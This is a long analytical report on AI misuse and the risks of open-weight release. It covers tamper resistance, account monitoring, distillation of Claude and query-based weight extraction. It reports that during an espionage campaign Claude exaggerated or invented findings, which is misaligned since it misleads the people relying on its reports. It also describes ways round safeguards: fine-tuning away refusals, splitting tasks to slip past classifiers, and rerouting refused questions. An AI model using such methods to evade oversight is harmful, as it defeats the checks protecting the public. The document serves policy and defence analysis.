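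The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text and 10,000 training steps, or updates to the weights. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those added safeguards, but didn't restore the filtered models' missing biology knowledge.

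The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed rent of $4 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that someone able to run 100 could easily run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The biology text they used belonged to a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to create. That cost may deter a lone attacker but, as with removing refusals, only one person has to pay it.

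Filtering also failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped prevent this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

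O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find such a text could also read it without the model. This is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring when a task requires combining many technical papers and adapting them to a new problem, because a capable model could do much of that work.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed harmful material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model trained without that cut. Half of a large dataset may be enough to learn from, but developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to say more. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about their filtering.

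### Why biology is easier than cybersecurity

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. A model trained on novels and recipes can't easily infer how a particular virus behaves. Filtering has worked much less well against general tendencies, such as writing insults, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

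Dangerous biology is a fairly specialised subject, so a developer can filter out much of it without ruining the model for most users. Cybersecurity is closer to a general skill. Repairing a flaw in a program requires understanding how somebody could exploit it, and both tasks depend on reading and writing code. If a developer filtered out all of this, few programmers would want the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities whose harmful and useful uses overlap this much.

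The gpt-oss tests support the same conclusion. When the model failed at hacking, it was usually because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, not because it lacked knowledge of computer security. Developers are working hard to fix these weaknesses because they also make models worse at ordinary work. A more capable general model will therefore tend to be a better hacker even if its training data contains nothing about attacks.

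That is worrying because cybersecurity has changed so quickly since the gpt-oss study, which rated every model it evaluated well below High. According to Thinking Machines, by April 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Filtering may also become less effective against biological risks. Thinking Machines warns that a capable model might infer some of what a filter had removed.

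### Tests of the safeguards in 2026

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make a model resist tampering, meaning changes to its weights or internal processing that undo its safeguards. Their inventors often report that these methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but when other people test them, the results are closer to the low figure Casper gave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for stronger methods.

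*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine forms of tampering, trying many settings for each. It counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model is of little use to an attacker if it has lost its abilities. Each model was vulnerable to at least one attack. After tampering, all 21 scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to be more robust.

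*TamperBench* mostly concerns models that contain dangerous knowledge but refuse to share it, so it doesn't settle whether filtering works. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge filtering more directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They report that after an easy change that left its behaviour the same, a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model relearned biology questions almost as well as an unfiltered one. They ran each experiment only three times, with far fewer training steps than O'Brien and colleagues had used. But if the result holds up, some of the resistance in the original study came from how the attackers trained the model rather than from its missing knowledge, and a developer could not safely rely on filtering as a reason to publish.

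### Knowledge in removable parts

Another drawback of filtering is that it takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer who wanted one model with advanced virology and another without it would have to train each separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both from a single training run. AE Studio, a technology company, did most of the work, in collaboration with Anthropic.

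Their method adds small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use everything it has already learned to predict the next word, but the updates go mostly or entirely to the virology module. The new knowledge collects there instead of spreading through the whole model. After training, the developer can keep the module for trusted users or delete it.

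The team tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as filtering had, and the model resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one. A method that tried to erase the knowledge after training did much worse, because fine-tuning restored most of it.

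Modules also helped when the team removed the labels from half of the training data. An ordinary filter lets unlabelled virology text through, and the whole model learns from it. With modules, much of that knowledge still ended up in the virology module, where the developer could delete it. This may be the method's main advantage, because real training data is never perfectly labelled.

The developer of an open-weight model could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and keep the complete version on its own machines. This would let it monitor or revoke access to those modules and patch them, while everyone else could keep the rest of the model. The developer would have to guard the complete version well, since a leak would release everything at once.

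No company is known to have released a model this way. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and the team measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could help someone carry out a harmful task. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them, a problem filtering also has with cybersecurity.

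Larger models pose a further problem. Deleting a module set them back further in relative terms, but Roland and colleagues note that they were still better than smaller models at the removed subjects. A developer that deleted the virology module from a very large model would therefore still have to test what was left before publishing it, and again guess how much an attacker could add later.

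## Seeing misuse: an espionage campaign on hosted Claude and a military chatbot built on Llama

The gpt-oss team had to guess what attackers would do with a model before anyone outside had it. After a release, a company that hosts its model can check such guesses against its records of what people ask for, but a developer that has published the weights usually has no such records. Two cases linked to the Chinese state illustrate the difference. In 2025, hackers used Claude on Anthropic's machines, and in 2024, military researchers built a chatbot on their own copy of Llama.

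### A campaign in Anthropic's records

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming tool. It traced the activity to a group it named GTG-1002, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

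Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and passed information to the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks and began work on a way to detect such campaigns earlier. It published its account on 13 November, and within two weeks the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) had asked the company to testify at a hearing in December.

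The hackers had disguised their purpose well enough to get started, and Anthropic noticed them only because the attack went on for so long. By then they had taken data from some victims. Anthropic also found signs that they had handed their access to other teams, and banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network. The warnings may therefore have done more good than the bans, because an organisation that knows about a break-in can look for the intruder. Anthropic could send them because it had records of whom the hackers had targeted.

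Outside experts doubted parts of the story, mainly the claim that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work with little human help. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, said he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Ars Technica also noted that few of the attacks had succeeded and that Anthropic had not detailed the hackers' tools. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* thought effective attacks of this kind still needed skilled people.

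Anthropic had conceded some of this, reporting that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its work. The company also corrected its summary a day after publication. It had first written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but Claude had made thousands in total at the peak, often several per second.

The criticism is mostly about how much of the work the AI did, and gives little reason to doubt that Anthropic found hackers on its service. But outsiders could not check Anthropic's account of either the AI's role or the hackers' presence, because only Anthropic had the records. Outsiders learn only what a host chooses to publish from its monitoring. Anthropic was also recommending Claude for defending against such attacks, so it stood to gain from a dramatic account.

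### What Meta could learn about ChatBIT

Meta had no comparable records of ChatBIT. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had described the chatbot in a paper that June. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. The researchers had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather and process intelligence and to help with operational decisions, according to The Japan Times (2024) in its version of the Reuters report. Anyone who read the paper could have learned this months before Reuters reported it.

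Llama's licence explicitly forbade military use, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, says the same of Llama 3's usage policy and calls enforcement a challenge. Meta could object, but it had no account to close or service to withdraw. To enforce the licence in court, it would have needed a judgement that could bind military institutions in China, over weights that copyright may not protect. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters he did not see how anyone could keep China away from such technology, because Chinese and American scientists work together too closely, as quoted in Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

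Which version of Llama the researchers used is also uncertain. The Japan Times identifies it as Llama 2, while The Decoder and Mobile World Live refer only to Llama 13B, which could mean the first LLaMA. If so, the researchers might have used the leaked files and never agreed to any terms from Meta.

Meta rejected the allegation that the chatbots had military applications, Mobile World Live reported. It may have been right that ChatBIT was of no military use, but it had no way of knowing, whereas Anthropic, which hosted Claude, could at least count GTG-1002's targets. The ChatBIT researchers described what they built and what they hoped it would do, which leaves open whether any military unit used the chatbot, how often, and for what.

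Meta also knew about ChatBIT only because the researchers chose to publish their work. A team that wanted secrecy could have built the same system without publishing. ChatBIT was probably not much of a threat, since the 13-billion-parameter Llama it used was a modest model and Chinese companies have since released far better ones. But Meta would have known just as little about a dangerous system built the same way.

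### A military researcher on Claude

Anthropic later found a user in China who seems to have had links to the same academy. It described the case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse it had disrupted since December 2025. The user had Claude write software for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defences. Anthropic could see that the software had about 16 modules and had gone through 12 versions, and that the user changed the default scenario partway through the project to 12 targets in Taiwan.

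Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to this user, which stopped Claude from writing more of the software. The user kept what Claude had already written and had connected it to a second model on an internal network, which Anthropic had no control over.

Anthropic faced the same limit in Mali. A consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the finished platform, which runs on the service's own machines with a local model. These users had a strong hosted model do the difficult engineering, then ran the result on a model they controlled, so the host could interrupt the engineering only while it was under way.

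### Five cases in biology

The September report also describes five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. The cases were hard to judge because much of the work could equally have led to vaccines or medicines.

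| Subject of the research | What Claude did | What Anthropic's biological classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Later helped edit research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Bird flu | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Drafted a grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
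| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and a design program | Let most of the work through |
| Toxins | Helped with redesign and progress reports | Let most of the work through |

The chikungunya case shows what monitoring can add to a filter. In May 2026 the classifier blocked a scientist's request for help with a grant application for work to make the virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Because the application named a military research institute, Anthropic looked further and found a platform through which dozens of life scientists were using Claude from countries where Anthropic does not sell it.

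Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing its platform on consumer subscriptions it had registered under new identities. It also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator presented the change as a fix for a model that refused too often. Meanwhile, the chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the documents.

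The classifiers worked better than the bans. In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. By Anthropic's own assessment, these gave mainly clerical help. Classifiers should be more robust than bans because they also cover accounts that the host has not linked to anyone.

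The classifier's limits are clearest in the other three cases. It was built to stop novices from making known weapons, but the users in these cases were experts doing research with plausible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably detect a person's intent from a technical question. It now thinks the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to approved users, with checks on people and institutions and some data retention.

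In one 30-day sweep, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts associated with state institutions it considers adversarial. Most were ordinary civilian science. As CBS News pointed out, the company could make the biological disclosure partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. If the scientists had used downloaded models, outsiders would have had to wait for publications or leaks, as they did with ChatBIT.

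### What a host misses

Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. Many of those users were surely not dangerous, since Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms or connecting from a country it does not serve. Some of the rise may also come from services that register thousands of fake accounts, partly so that rival developers can query Claude in bulk. The total reflects how easy it is to open new accounts at least as much as how closely Anthropic is watching.

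Attackers can also use somebody else's account. A French-speaking activist hacker used stolen API keys to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations. A separate criminal group used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. Until somebody notices the theft, the provider's records link the activity to the key's rightful owner.

Other users divide a job into harmless-looking pieces. An Iranian user spread work on malicious software across 16 organisations registered on Claude's free service. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work across many short sessions.

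A made-up example shows what this does to a filter. Suppose that the filter would catch 90% of requests for an entire harmful job. The user instead divides the job into 20 pieces, each so ordinary that the filter flags only 2% of them. If the flags are independent, the chance that it flags at least one piece is

1 − 0.98^20

or about 33%. One flag may still be enough if the host can connect the accounts. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing a swarm of attack drones, and the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. But a host that examines each account separately may find a single harmless-looking piece and move on.

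Misuse is harder to see when the work is split among different companies' models. An app studio in China ran a network of deceptive dating apps, using Claude to write the conversations and other companies' models to handle pictures and short replies. No provider could see the whole operation in its own records. Anthropic told the other companies what it had found, which is useful only if a provider hosts the other models.

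Some customers also have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. Businesses with confidential material have good reasons to want this. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its customers were asking, and after the bans those customers still reached Claude through partners that kept no data. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators have much less to examine afterwards, which makes misuse almost as hard to detect as it is with a downloaded model.

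These serious gaps make monitoring considerably weaker than one would expect from the argument against releasing weights. But some of the people who exploited the gaps were still caught, and exploiting them required false identities, stolen keys and foreign relays, which someone running a downloaded model doesn't need.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that the records themselves deterred attackers, because even those who escaped notice at first risked exposing their methods and targets. Anthropic's reports describe many people who were not deterred, but they can't show how many others were, because people who stay away leave no records.

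### Hosts of open-weight models

Supporters of open weights can reasonably reply that many people use the largest open-weight models through hosting companies, because the models are too big for ordinary computers. A hosting company has nearly the same powers over its customers as Anthropic has over Claude's, which is why Kapoor and colleagues thought developers could arrange some monitoring with hosts.

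It is much less clear which hosts look for misuse. Some can evidently collect conversations on a large scale. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot, which develop open-weight models, fed their own users' conversations into Claude to get training data. A company able to do that could also search conversations for signs of an attack, though it may have less reason to. A reader commenting on Saxe's essay guessed that monitoring by outside hosts might help explain why criminals had not widely adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, but also mentioned how hard the models are to set up.

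Other hosts do the opposite, like the start-up that sells access to abliterated models. Since several companies can offer the same weights, a customer banned by one host can take the same prompts to a less careful one. The developer can't make hosts keep records or report what they see unless its licence requires this and the developer can enforce it.

Telling the developer about a problem may not help either. CBS News reported that Mindgard, a security company, bypassed the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and alerted Moonshot, but had not heard back. Even if Moonshot had fixed the version on its own servers, other hosts would have had to choose to adopt the fix.

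### The price of privacy

Monitoring by commercial hosts matters less if the people most worth watching can afford to run a model themselves, and Saxe thinks they can. He estimates that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that many users consider nearly as good as the best hosted ones, runs on eight of Nvidia's H200 processors "in a warehouse somewhere". Eight processors of that kind cost about $200,000, according to Solaiman and colleagues' figure.

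Renting is cheaper for a short campaign. At an assumed $4 an hour for each processor, eight of them cost about $7,700 for ten days and $23,000 for a month. That is too expensive for most hobbyists but negligible for a state intelligence service. A criminal in Anthropic's September report hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data, and a month's rent would have been at most about 1.5% of that. The company that owns the machines would know who was paying, though it would not ordinarily see what the model wrote.

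Besides the cost, anyone running their own model has to set up the machines and keep them running, and the ready-made service from Anthropic or OpenAI may still give better results. That may be why criminals were still stealing Claude keys in 2026 when they could have downloaded a model for free. Saxe expects compressed versions of GLM-5.2 to need less hardware. He also expects a black market in private hosting, like those for stolen passwords and malicious software. If 100 customers shared the $23,000 a month, each would pay $230 before the seller's profit, and none would need to know how to run the model.

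## Copying a hosted model through its answers

A host also has a commercial reason to watch its customers, because some of them collect its model's answers to train a competing model. This practice, called distillation, is the best argument that hosted access gives away nearly as much as publishing the weights. An attacker who uses a hosted fine-tuning service never receives the altered model, but a company that distils a hosted model keeps the resulting copy on its own machines, and the host cannot withdraw it even if it closes the company's accounts.

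### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with it. This broke Anthropic's terms of service, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted |
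|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Using tools over many steps, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The companies gained access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is only about 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to look at what the accounts had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is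 harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses and other data attached to the requests. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but doesn't say how many of the campaign's 13 million exchanges had already taken place. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its launch.

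### Replies from China

None of the three companies had publicly answered the charges when TechInformed reported on them. Liu (2026) noted in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of similar conduct in a memo to a House committee earlier that month, and that DeepSeek had not commented on that accusation either.

The nearest thing to a reply came in July, after US officials said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joking that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, which he counted from Fable 5's return on 1 July to Kimi K3's launch. Fable 5 had also been available for three days in June before its suspension, but even with those days, Moonshot had less than three weeks of public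 access to it before the launch.

In September three US agencies backed the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy for developing AI. The advisory should have been more careful, since its list of models it says DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released months after R1.

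On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, the state newspaper Global Times reported (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, which is largely true. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes court testimony in which Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Anthropic's critics also saw a double standard. In September 2025, the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

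Access risk depends less on whether distillation is fair than on whether it happens and how good the copies are. Outsiders can't easily check either of the last two. Anthropic has not published the data behind its attributions of distillation campaigns, and it used those campaigns to argue for chip export limits it already supported.

### How answers transfer ability

The copier sends prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the answers. As with Llama 2-Chat, the training reduces −log p(y | x), where p is now the student's probability. The average of this quantity over the teacher's answers equals

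H + D

H depends only on how varied the teacher's answers are, so training the student cannot change it. D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on the copier's prompts, and is zero only when they match. Training therefore pushes D towards zero, and the student comes to answer those prompts much as the teacher does.

Prompts the copier never sends don't enter the average. On those, the student has only its earlier training and whatever carries over from the prompts the copier did send. The copier therefore needs a great many prompts covering the abilities it wants. It also gets less from each answer than the developer would. In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan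 Lambert, points out that hosted services don't reveal enough for this, so the copier can train only on the words the teacher produced.

The copier also needs a capable model to start from, because a small or poorly trained student may imitate the teacher's style without gaining its skill. *Imprinting* (2026) repeats a warning from Gudibande and colleagues (2024) that imitating a teacher's outputs doesn't necessarily recover its abilities.

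Reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what the best models can do, also limits how much a copier can gain from another model's answers. Most of the computing power it uses goes into generating attempts at tasks by the model being trained. A copier can ask Claude to write tasks or grade results, as DeepSeek allegedly did, but Claude's attempts can't replace those of the copier's own model.

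### How much the student gains

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested distillation from three hosted models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The student model was a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama.

| Training of the student | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Harder maths problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from a hosted model | 52% to 55% | 12% to 16% |

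Training on the hosted models' worked solutions raised the student's score on the school problems by about 50 percentage points more than training on final answers alone, compared with 1 to 5 points more on the harder problems. Part of the large gain may come from the student learning to write out its steps, which it could have learned from many other teachers.

Student models that are already good gain less from distillation. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), distillation raised the score of a student with 0.6 billion parameters by 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics. A student with 1.7 billion gained 2.6 points, one with 4 billion gained nothing, and one with 8 billion lost a point. The 4-billion-parameter student started at only 48%, so it still had room to improve. The method trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities, and hosted services usually give too little information to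 do this, so these results are only indirect evidence about copying Claude.

A copier can gain more from a hosted teacher by asking it for advice than by imitating its responses. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student attempts long tasks itself, consults a teacher that it can only query, and then uses the advice to learn from its own attempts. The full method scored 59.8, compared with 55.4 when the student imitated the teacher's responses and 52.1 when it learned from its own successes without the teacher. On programming work, a 9-billion-parameter student trained this way almost matched a 35-billion-parameter model of the same generation. The gain is considerable, but the student is still some way from matching the best hosted models.

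All of these students were far smaller than the models that Moonshot or MiniMax sell. There are only estimates for the actual campaigns. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the other two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, with MiniMax collecting most of them. By comparison, he and his colleagues had fine-tuned their open model Olmo 3 on a 20-billion-token dataset. He concluded that this much text could meaningfully improve a model but was probably not crucial to what these companies had achieved.

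*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees. It argues that answers from a frontier model are a good way to get a new model to start reasoning, but that Chinese companies would manage without them. In the later *How distillation is used today*, Lambert, writing as natolambert, expected the benefit to keep shrinking as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training, and added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. These arguments are hard to reconcile with the US agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. Neither side has compared a large model trained with the copied answers to one trained without them.

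In September, Anthropic reported that its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the copying campaigns had collected. It also found that a distilled model could get better at dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. The company published no figures. If the second finding is right, it is more worrying than any of the mathematics scores, because a filter that blocks dangerous questions would not stop the copy from becoming dangerous.

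In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's view that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch, but cannot bring them level or put them ahead. The first claim fits the short capability lag that others have estimated, although that lag also reflects everything else these developers do. The second is better read as a forecast about companies that are short of chips than as a law of distillation. Imitation alone can at best reduce D to zero, but a student model can go on to learn from its own attempts. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he thinks much of this came from distilling Opus.

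### One layer for twenty dollars

Distillation copies a model's behavior, but a few researchers have tried to recover a hosted model's weights by querying it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to get exact weights from commercial language models this way.

They recovered the last layer, which turns the model's internal result into a score for every token it might write next. The internal result is a list of h numbers, and the layer is a table of weights W with one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns. For a prompt x, the scores are

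scores(x) = W · g(x)

where g(x) is the list of h numbers. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand. The scores therefore look like 100,000 separate numbers, but h numbers determine all of them. Once someone has collected the scores for h different prompts, the scores for any further prompt are just a combination of those already collected. The point at which this happens reveals h, and the collected scores also reveal W, except for a choice of coordinates that makes no difference to what the layer does.

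For less than $20, the team recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and learned that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost less than $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards.

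The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it would be a table of 32,000 by 8,192 weights, or about 262 million weights, which is 0.4% of the model. That layer can't generate text by itself. Methods that copy whole networks exist for much simpler models, but they don't work on production language models, partly because customers can send only words, not the arbitrary numbers those methods need.

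The attack relied on services that revealed some of the model's probabilities and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. Anyone who had already copied the layer would still have it, but anyone who tried later faced a stronger defence, which the companies could also apply to their next models. A developer that has published weights has handed over every layer and can't protect them by changing a service.

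### The campaigns after February

Anthropic closed the accounts it knew about, but the companies soon returned. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot had over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. DeepSeek had 12.1 million in two weeks of July, about 80 times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February. Alibaba ran the largest campaign, with over 151 million exchanges from May to July. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

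At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, DeepSeek could have collected its original 150,000 exchanges in about 72 minutes, and MiniMax could have collected its 13 million in less than five days. A host that takes a week to notice such a campaign may find that it has already finished.

Resellers make detection even harder. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Claude to students, professors and programmers in China at 70% to 90% below the official price. Sellers make fake identity documents, and sometimes recruit real people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. Some can charge so little because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI companies. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime trained on conversations it bought from such vendors.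 A company that buys these records never has to contact Claude itself, so Anthropic may see only ordinary use.

Anthropic had more success in protecting particular abilities. The Chinese company Z.ai tried to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. A host can therefore keep an ability from copiers by restricting who may use it, but only while no other host offers the same ability with fewer precautions.

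Defences against copying also affect honest customers. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training but also gives ordinary users less information. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers, so a customer whom the host wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it.

### Distillation and download compared

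| | Downloading published weights | Distilling a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Exact copy | Partial, and probably best on the tasks the copier asked about |
| Cost | Free, apart from the hardware to run it | Millions of answers, a good base model and the computing power to train it |
| Who can do it | Anyone with enough storage | A team that can already train strong models |
| Detection | The developer seldom knows who has a copy | Often possible, but sometimes late, and difficult if the copier buys transcripts |
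| Stopping it midway | Impossible once other people hold copies | Possible for further answers, but not for those already collected |

The answers cost much less than training a leading model from scratch. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost between $2.3 million and $6 million, or perhaps $0.2 million to $1.8 million with the grey market's discounts. But a company that spends $2 million on Claude's answers still has to build or download a good model to train on them, and pay for the training.

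That rules out a lone criminal, who could download an open-weight model in an afternoon. But only one capable company has to copy the model and publish the resulting weights for others to use them. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their models, so whatever they have learned from Claude eventually becomes available to everyone, without Anthropic's safeguards. Neither they nor Anthropic can reverse such a release.

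Publishing weights gives others an exact copy of the model and also makes distillation easier. Anyone with the file can read the model's full output probabilities and generate as many answers as their hardware allows, with no account for a host to close. Lambert also suspects that open models may simply be easier to learn from.

To show that the two routes are nearly equal, someone would have to measure how much of the gap between student and teacher the copied answers close. On any given test, that share is

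r = (copy − base) / (original − base)

where "base" is the score of the same student after equally expensive training without the teacher's answers. If the base scores 40, the original 80 and the copy 60, then r is 0.5. Downloaded weights have an r of 1 on every test. Hosted access would leak nearly as much if r came close to 1 even on tasks that the copier had never asked about, if the copier needed few enough exchanges to finish before the host noticed, and if people without a frontier laboratory could do it. None of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 comes close to showing all of this.

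For a single dangerous ability, a lower r could be enough. If a model is dangerous once it scores 60 on a test of hacking or virology, a copy that scores 60 is dangerous even if the original scores 80. Anthropic's unpublished research on distilled models covers these subjects. Publishing the scores would do more to settle the question than publishing more counts of accounts and exchanges.

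## Permanence as a benefit: Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot launched a hosted service for Kimi K3, the model that US officials accused it of distilling from Fable 5. It promised on the model's download page, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), to release the weights on 27 July, and did so. Between the launch and the release, American officials discussed how to discourage companies from using Chinese models, and a group of technology companies wrote an open letter against restricting open weights. The group conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argued that users benefit greatly from models that no provider controls.

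### Kimi K3 and the talk of restrictions

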